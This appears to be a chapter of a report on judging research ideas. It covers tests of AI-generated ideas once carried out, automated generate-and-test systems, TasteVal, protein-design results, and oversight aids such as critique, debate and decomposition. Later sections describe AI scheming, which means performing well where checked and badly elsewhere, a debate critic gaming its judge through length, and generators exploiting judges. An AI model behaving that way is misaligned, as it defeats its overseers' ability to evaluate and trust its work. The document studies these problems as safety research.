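Somebody had already thought the work in these records worth publishing, even in the "limited" tier, as with Mathlib's theorems. The judges have therefore had little training in rejecting work like the kettle study. A citation also shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, but it doesn't show that the paper benefited a patient or a passenger. The railway company has the same problem if its files record only which suggestions it adopted. It would learn more by comparing complaints and passenger numbers before and after each change, at least for the suggestions it tried.

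## Testing ideas in practice

The surest way to find out whether an idea works is to carry it out. That can take months, so most comparisons of human and machine-written ideas end once the proposals have been rated. In two linked studies at Stanford University, researchers also had ideas carried out and compared the ratings from before and after.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, which included coding, mathematics and social bias. It produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which about 200 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged a tournament to select the AI entries. A language model rewrote all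 the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. They also expected the AI ideas to work slightly better (5.47 against 5.13), but chance could explain that gap. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea, but at only 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was. The human writers may not have offered their best work. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

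In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told its source. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average and wrote up the results in a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing which ideas were AI-generated.

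| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' scores then fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, leaving the human ideas ahead on all four. That lead is significant on every measure except novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but on none if the reviews of each project are averaged, which leaves 43 data points. Averaging is safer, because four or five reviews of one project all reflect whatever went right or wrong in it. So there is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak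 evidence that they ended up worse.

The 24 AI ideas may have happened to get generous reviewers at first, which would explain some of the fall. They scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. But their later score of 4.13 is also far below 5.5, so generous reviewing is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

The first reviewers had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". The later reviewers could see the results. One AI idea for making a model's answers more empathetic worked hardly better than simply asking the model for empathy. Another needed a lot of computing power, and others lacked comparisons with well-known methods. A careful reader might have noticed the missing comparisons in the plan, but the first reviewers rarely mentioned such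 problems.

Practical limits explain a small part of the gap. One AI proposal about cultural role-play excited a reviewer because native speakers would assess the results. To save time and money, the researcher carrying it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. The same change affected six AI ideas and no human ones, but when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

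On most measures, an idea's score before anyone tried it was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. A reward model trained on the first ratings could therefore predict reviewers' opinions well but predict poorly which ideas work.

All the ideas were about prompting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer models may propose ideas that do better when tested. The reviewers' trouble predicting results has less to do with the model, though it may be smaller in fields where a plan is a better guide to the outcome.

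### Running every candidate

If a program can carry out an idea and score it within minutes, nobody has to choose which ideas to test. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. One of its problems was to find large *cap sets*, collections of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point in n dimensions is a list of n digits, all 0, 1 or 2, and lines can wrap round the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points. Beyond six dimensions, nobody knew the largest possible size. FunSearch looked for programs that build these sets:

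1. A person writes a function that scores any solution, here by counting its points, and supplies a simple starting program.
2. The system picks two earlier programs, favouring high scorers, and asks a language model to write a better one.
3. It runs the new program, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. It keeps several separate populations of programs. From time to time it deletes the worst half of the populations and restarts them from good programs in the others.

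FunSearch took about a million attempts to find a program that built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. The search can succeed even when good programs are so rare that a human reviewer would give up, because the scorer rejects almost every bad program and each failure uses only a little computer time.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, evolves whole programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as using the same pairing of a language model with automatic evaluators. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists uses of AlphaEvolve including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits and multiplying matrices. People still do an important part of the job. When engineers used AlphaEvolve on code for computing with encrypted data, a programmer first supplied instructions, example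 code and an evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

Writing the evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For example, if a bakery asks for the shortest delivery route but forgets to require that every shop gets its bread, a route of zero kilometres will score best. The baker will spot that mistake at once, but other missing requirements may be harder to notice.

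Many fields don't have a good scorer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* names complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as areas that often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. Testing a new way of teaching fractions, for example, takes a school term, and the results depend on the teacher as well as the method.

AI research is an intermediate case, because a computer can run the experiments but each one takes a while. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model proposes ideas in words, a model turns each idea into code, and a cluster of computers runs the code. In each round, the system tried variations on ideas that had beaten the starting method, as well as entirely new ideas. It searched for ways to make a small model as accurate as possible at mathematics within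 a fixed training time, and for ways to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

| Goal | Starting method | Best after ten rounds | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the first row is from the best student in a Stanford course, and the one in the second row is from a public contest that has attracted many skilled programmers. The search did about as well as the best student, but its training method took more than nine times as long as the contest record. In mathematics, much of the winning idea's success also came from carefully adjusting settings.

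Si and colleagues then used the test results as a reward for training a generator. The average accuracy its ideas achieved rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with ideas that failed to run counted as zero. But the best idea in each batch, which is usually the only one a researcher keeps, didn't get better. On the other goal, two simple and familiar changes made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. Complicated ideas crashed more often, so the generator learned to avoid them.

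An idea can also fail a test because whoever carried it out did so badly. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote code for its own ideas in mathematics, the code ran for 84% of them, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. Anyone who treats a crash as evidence against an idea will reject some good ideas, mostly ambitious ones.

### Predicting a result before paying for it

Even an automatic test uses resources, so it would help to predict the result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of making a chatbot break its rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict, from descriptions alone, which method did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They also gave it a tool that searched for earlier papers and summarised them. In every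 test pair, at least one method had appeared after the model's training data ended.

The predictor saw each pair in both orders, and a changed answer counted as wrong.

| Predictor | Pairs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 | 51.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 on language models | 64.4% |
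| Five experts, majority vote | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 | 60.0% |

The experts were researchers familiar with the topics, and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the trained model was right on 29. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so part of the model's lead may be luck. The figure for the best experts overstates their skill, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their results on those same pairs. Still, neither the panel nor the best individuals did well, which is consistent with how the Stanford reviewers struggled to predict what would work.

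A new method in a published paper usually beats the older one it is compared with, so a model could score well on published papers by always choosing the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that their model did about equally well whether or not the newer method had won. It also did about as well when they added the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea. They then tested it on 35 unpublished ideas, some of them machine-written, that researchers had carried out for a separate study. Its accuracy there was 63.6%, better than guessing but well below the 77% it reached on published ideas.

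The follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards to test whether models could predict which idea would do better on a particular benchmark. This question is more useful to someone with a particular goal, because a method can do better on most benchmarks but worse on the one that matters to them. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card, scored 77.1%, up from 20% or 30% (the paper gives both figures). GPT-5 scored 61.1% without such training.

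Mule and colleagues also trained a version to explain its choice before making it. Its accuracy was 71.35%, almost six points lower than without explanations. Wen and colleagues had found a much larger drop, to 48%, when they trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning. A laboratory might still prefer the version that explains its choice, since a person can check the explanation for false assumptions. But an explanation that reads well may not give the real reason for the model's choice.

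Mule and colleagues' main test set covers the same years as the training set, so a model could do well partly by learning what worked in that period. They report that the skill carried over to a second set, with papers from 2024 onwards in areas such as speech and chemistry, and to the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected.

A screening model has to avoid discarding the best ideas, but it doesn't have to pick the better of two good ones. Xu and colleagues trained the screening model for their generate-and-test system only on comparisons between the top 5% of earlier proposals and the rest. It kept more of the best new proposals than a model trained to predict every proposal's score. General language models given instructions but no training for this task did worse, and showing one of them four similar proposals with their results made no significant difference.

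### TasteVal

Research usually involves a series of tests, and each result affects what to try next. *TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark by Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe, measures how well a model or a person chooses these tests. A "Researcher" receives a fixed problem in AI research, such as selecting training data, and describes an experiment in words. Another AI model, the "Coder", writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Coder is the same for everyone, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip.

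The human Researchers were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They read up on the field first, for pay, and couldn't use AI to plan experiments. At least two tried each of the eight problems, and the best human attempt on each became the standard of comparison. The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a result / model's computing time to reach the same result

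If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert finishes with after 40, the multiplier is 2. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in the previous section comes from this measure. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because there are only eight problems and results vary greatly between them. It supports the claim that the model was ahead of the best human attempts on problems like these, but the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

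The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher who doesn't repeat experiments will sometimes build on a lucky result.

TasteVal also tested how well models could predict the score of the next experiment in an attempt after seeing the earlier experiments and their scores. The team divided each error by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next, so an error of 2 points counted as 0.5 if scores usually moved by 4. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because of random variation, even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models were about halfway between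 these two errors, which would let a researcher skip some experiments but not most of them.

All eight problems come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. To see how much this mattered, the team hid the scoring on four of them, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The 0.54 figure also compares a model that couldn't see its scores with experts who could.

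The benchmark leaves out the choice of problem, which Sherburn and Jaffe count as part of research taste, so a high multiplier doesn't show that a model can choose problems worth studying. The political science test in the previous section covered both questions and design, and most models did much better on design. Good results on TasteVal didn't require original ideas either. In 540 of the models' final entries and in the experts' entries, a language model that searched the literature found no entirely new component.

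### Websites and proteins

Companies with large websites have tested a great many ideas that their teams thought were good enough to build. In an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, a site shows a change to a random group of visitors and compares them with the rest. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu put the rate at about 10% to 20% for products that engineers have already improved many times, such as the search engines Google and Bing.

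Judges also miss good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested lengthening the headlines of Bing's ads. The idea had a low priority and waited more than six months until an engineer tried it. The longer headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

When few changes help, a positive test result is less trustworthy, as it is with any other judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes help. Typical experiments would detect about 80 of them, but would also give positive results by chance for about 2.5% of the other 900, or 22. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would then be false. Testing the apparent successes again would remove nearly all the false ones, but would also miss about 16 of the 80 real improvements.

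Laboratory tests of proteins are slower and more expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes tests of small proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. Each was supposed to bind, or stick, to one of five human proteins that matter in disease. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), points out that specialised biology models supplied the sequences of building blocks and chose which candidates to make. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of the whole process and doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 would do by itself.

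凤凰网 compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had partly different targets, and the choice of targets can change the average success rate a good deal. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report. If each target had the same number of designs, the success rate would be about 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA.

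The success rate also depends on the starting point. In a second experiment, the models redesigned the parts of existing antibody fragments that touch the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Changing something that already works is much easier than inventing it, so the higher rate isn't a sign of progress over the 10.9%.

A success rate can also refer to targets instead of designs. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for proteins that its Claude models had designed and two outside laboratories had tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* gives the headline result as success against 14 of 15 targets. There were 1,320 designs, an average of 88 per target. If success means that at least one design binds, and each design has an independent 5% chance of binding, then 88 designs will succeed 99% of the time. The rate per target is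 the right one for a laboratory that needs a single working protein and can test 88 designs, but a laboratory that can test only five needs the rate per design.

Anthropic reported the outcome of every design, including those from failed campaigns, and explained that it left out a sixteenth target because the protein had clumped together during the tests. This makes the results more useful to others, because a published success rate means little if the laboratory reports only the campaigns that went well, and failures are also needed to train a screening model. To choose a screening method, Anthropic used 3,532 earlier designs from other work, of which 391 (11%) had bound. The GPT-6 designs bound at about the same rate.

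### When a good result is not yet a benefit

None of these proteins has helped a patient. As oaoage explains, a protein that binds its target still has to pass tests of whether it sticks to other things, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Faisal (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that binding is a long way from a working drug. If half of the remaining candidates passed each of those four tests, about two of the 35 would be left, and they would still have to work in people. Doctors already treat psoriasis with antibodies that block IL-17A, so a new protein with the same effect would be valuable only if it were better for some patients, or cheaper.

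Sometimes the measured outcome improves but people are worse off. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Everyone involved had understood the measure, but they wrongly assumed that whatever improved the heartbeat would also keep people alive.

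Kohavi and colleagues describe a milder case at Bing. A bug made the search engine show very poor results, and searches per person rose by over 10% and revenue per person by over 30%. People had to search again, and the advertisements looked better by comparison. Judged by these two measures, which the company cared about, the bug would have ranked among its best ideas. How often people came back to the site would have been a better measure, though it changes slowly and needs a longer experiment. Social media feeds have the same problem, since time on the site can rise while users like the content less.

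A result may also fail to carry over to other conditions. Si and colleagues warn that the ideas that did best on their small models might not help large ones, which they didn't test. Similarly, a new layout that works in a shop's busiest branch might not work in its other branches.

The clinic whose patients forget their appointments is in a better position, because it could send reminders to a random half of its patients for a month and count how many in each half turn up. If the aim is to fill empty appointments, attendance is almost the benefit itself, and the clinic only has to allow for the cost of the messages and any annoyance to patients. If the aim is better health, attendance is an early step, and a month is too short to see the effect on health. The clinic could follow both groups for a year and compare, for example, their blood pressure. Blood pressure is still a proxy for health,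 but a patient who turned up and received the wrong treatment would no longer count as a success.

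## Judging ideas that people cannot assess unaided

Suppose an AI system proposes a way to get rid of the algae that cover a town's lake in green scum every summer. The algae feed on phosphorus, some of which seeps out of the mud on the lake bed. The town could spend £400,000 on spreading a clay over the mud to lock the phosphorus in, and the system predicts 15 years of clear water. Nobody on the town council knows any lake chemistry. The council could quickly test whether the clay binds phosphorus in a tank of lake water, but no quick test can show whether the lake will still be clear in 15 years.

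The council couldn't have written this plan. It might still be able to judge it, if judging an idea is easier than producing one.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product, which is practically impossible, although a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of sudoku puzzles and of websites like Instagram, which take a team years to write although anyone can quickly see whether they work.

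NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP problems can't show that checking is usually easy, because they are easy to check by definition. For other problems, checking a solution is harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A judge can avoid much of this difficulty by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop. The council could likewise send back any plan it can't follow, though it might lose the best plan.

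In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike claims that people miss many bugs in a large program, but that if a model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. This seems right, but confirming one bug is different from confirming that no others remain.

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, doubts that judging is generally easy. The post explains a disagreement with Paul Christiano, a researcher who is more hopeful about delegating AI safety work to AI. Wentworth expects that most objects around the house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator, have faults that a buyer would gladly pay to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Even a mathematical proof that one fridge best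 suited Wentworth's values wouldn't help, because Wentworth couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

Waiting for the result may not help either. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of a product that then fails. A worker may be unable to tell whether their part caused the failure. If the lake turns green again in year six, the council may not know whether the clay failed or a farmer upstream started using more fertiliser.

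One reader replied that buyers don't need a perfect fridge, only a better one than they could make in the time they have. Another pointed out that a reviewer can send back confusing work, so the danger is in work the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. Both replies are convincing for fridges, where a hidden fault usually costs a little money. They are weaker when a single missed fault could outweigh all the benefits, for example if the clay slowly poisoned the fish. Wentworth thinks there is a real chance that people could successfully hand most AI safety work to AI, but doesn't expect this to usually work.

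### Critiques written by a model

If the judge doesn't know what to ask, another model can suggest it:

1. The generator produces a proposal.
2. A second model, the critic, lists specific faults and where to find them.
3. The judge checks each fault and ignores those that turn out to be wrong.
4. The judge decides on the basis of the faults that remain.

A critic might tell the council that the plan leaves out a stream that carries phosphorus from nearby farms into the lake. The council had not thought of the stream, but anyone can look up how much phosphorus it carries.

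*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI in which people looked for flaws in short summaries of a text, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. The writers of some summaries had deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw. People found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The summary writers judged that 73% of the flaws people reported without help were real, compared with 71% with help, so the critiques had not simply made people accept more complaints. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them only about ten minutes.

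Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that can recognise a bad answer can explain what is wrong with it. They compared three abilities on one scale:

- **Generating:** the quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discriminating:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model chooses by its own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the choice depends on how serious a flaw the model's critique identifies, according to a person.

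One way to measure quality is to compare the chosen answer with the first of the two. Half the time they are the same answer, which counts as half a win, so even a perfect choice scores only 75%, while generating scores 50%. Suppose discriminating scores 62% and critiquing 57%. The gap is then 12 points between generating and discriminating, 7 between generating and critiquing, and 5 between critiquing and discriminating. The 5-point gap is the part of the model's ability to spot bad answers that people don't gain from its critiques.

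For the summaries, discriminating did better than critiquing, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. For addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, critiquing did better. One possible reason for the gap on summaries is that a model may recognise a careless writer's style and expect a flaw without having found one. The models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters to the council, because a reward model might correctly give the lake plan a low score without identifying a fault that anyone could check.

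In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers with a defense from the strong model but no critic.

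The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judge improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that the council should look up the stream's figures before believing the critic. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

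### Debate between models

A critic can also mislead, so it may help to let the other side reply. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* for this purpose in 2018:

1. Two copies of a capable model take opposite sides of a question.
2. Each argues its case and answers the other's points for a fixed number of turns.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

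Proponents of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, which would give the honest side an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Advice of this kind can be worse than none. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges with a single adviser often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

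In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single model.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a wrong one, so the team could see whether people changed their minds in the right direction.

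| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. However, the debate group started 10 points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. The debate group had roughly 90 people, so its final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points and is not clearly better than guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that a single person's verdict after a debate is reliable.

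Accuracy had already reached 63.0% after the debate, and the group discussion did not improve it. The votes were recalculated from answers that people had given separately. A council that has listened to a debate might therefore do better to vote straight away than to discuss it first. It could also ask how confident each member is. Participants who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

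Debate was less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and critic were each rewarded according to their share of the votes. The judge increasingly accepted wrong solutions when training had no critic, but stayed accurate for much longer when it had one. Adding the critic also raised the solver's best accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training against the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training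 without a critic and training with the correct answers.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The team solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or fewer, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly.

### Smaller questions

*Decomposition* means splitting a judgement into smaller questions, answering each one and combining the answers. If a question is still too hard, the judge can split it again. People or models can answer the questions, and a person can check any answer that looks doubtful.

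Here is how the council might split the judgement of the lake plan, with invented figures.

| Smaller question | What a councillor can settle | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan deal with most of the phosphorus? | No. Monitoring records show 300 kg a year from the mud and 500 kg from the stream. | That the samples were accurate |
| Would treating the mud alone stop the algae? | Whether the plan names any lake where a similar cut was enough | Whether this lake would respond in the same way |
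| Will the clay work for 15 years? | The longest follow-up that the plan cites is eight years. | What happens after that |
| Is the clay safe for fish? | Whether anyone has tested it on the species in this lake | Whether the test would detect slow harm |
| Is a clear lake worth £400,000? | What the townspeople would give up to pay for it | The forecast of how clear the lake would be |

Even if the clay works perfectly, five-eighths of the phosphorus will keep arriving. The council can send the plan back without learning any chemistry, because nobody has shown that treating the smaller source would be enough. One confirmed fault like this can be enough to reject a plan. If the system returns with a plan that also deals with the stream, the council will still have to trust somebody about the chemistry before approving it, because approval depends on every important part being right.

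Splitting the question worked because somebody thought to ask about the stream. If the smaller questions had covered only the clay, the price and the delivery date, the answers could all have been reassuring. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a real failure of this kind. Delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, but failed completely when the task was to detect deception by an AI assistant. The answers to the smaller questions described what a conversation was about but didn't address the original question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

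Splitting also doesn't always lead to easier questions. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change.

A person can also carry out a simple check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses two error rates, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often the person makes a mistake. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes at most 15% of the time. It would pass three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't catch a mistake the person makes every time, such as misreading grams as kilograms.

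### Proposals for AI safety research

AI safety research has many ideas that are hard to judge, as the low agreement among researchers in the TASTE study suggests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains part of the difficulty by sorting research according to how people can evaluate it:

- **"Number go up":** the work aims to improve a measured score, such as how rarely a model lies in a test.
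- **"Normal science":** people have to interpret results and decide which experiments are interesting, but they can test predictions or check the mathematics.
- **"Conceptual research":** neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the matter, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing, as in much of philosophy.

These categories don't depend on how deep the thinking is. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

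AI systems already do well at the first kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents found training methods that beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven safety problems they compared, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, warns that this success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

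A proposal for deciding whether a very capable future system is safe to release would be much harder to judge, because nobody can safely release the system to see what happens. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the system itself. AI systems that do research may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

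Even a set of correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and all will miss the fault if it is false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the fault is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and decomposition don't yet have a good way to handle such shared errors. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Splitting a question remains useful if people can judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for safety research.

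Carlsmith also doubts that these aids can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't judge new string theory research, even if they split up the task and listened to AI models debate it. But Carlsmith's immediate goal is for AI to do research as well as the best human experts. Experts should find that research easier to evaluate than research far beyond their own level.

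People can also judge the source of an idea, much as a patient who can't assess an operation might ask about the surgeon's record. If the source is an AI system, they can study its internal workings and its behaviour on questions with known answers to predict how it will behave on other questions. The prediction could fail if the system is *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. Such a system could give good answers where people can check them and deliberately bad ones elsewhere.

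Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of safety research first. Researchers could then use the extra labour to test critiques, debate and other aids, and to look for scheming, before relying on AI for conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the aids on questions that experts can answer but other people can't, and using the experts' answers to check whether the aids work. The council could test its AI adviser in a similar way by asking it to predict how other lakes fared after treatment, choosing lakes whose results the adviser hasn't already read.

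## When ideas are chosen to please the judge

The council's adviser might predict correctly how most lakes fared and still recommend a bad plan for this one. Checking such predictions measures a judge's accuracy on ordinary cases, but people act on the ideas the judge ranks highest, which it has usually overrated. The problem is worse if a generator has learned from the judge's scores, because the generator may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

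### The selection effect

Suppose the true values of 1,000 ideas follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each idea's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top idea scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

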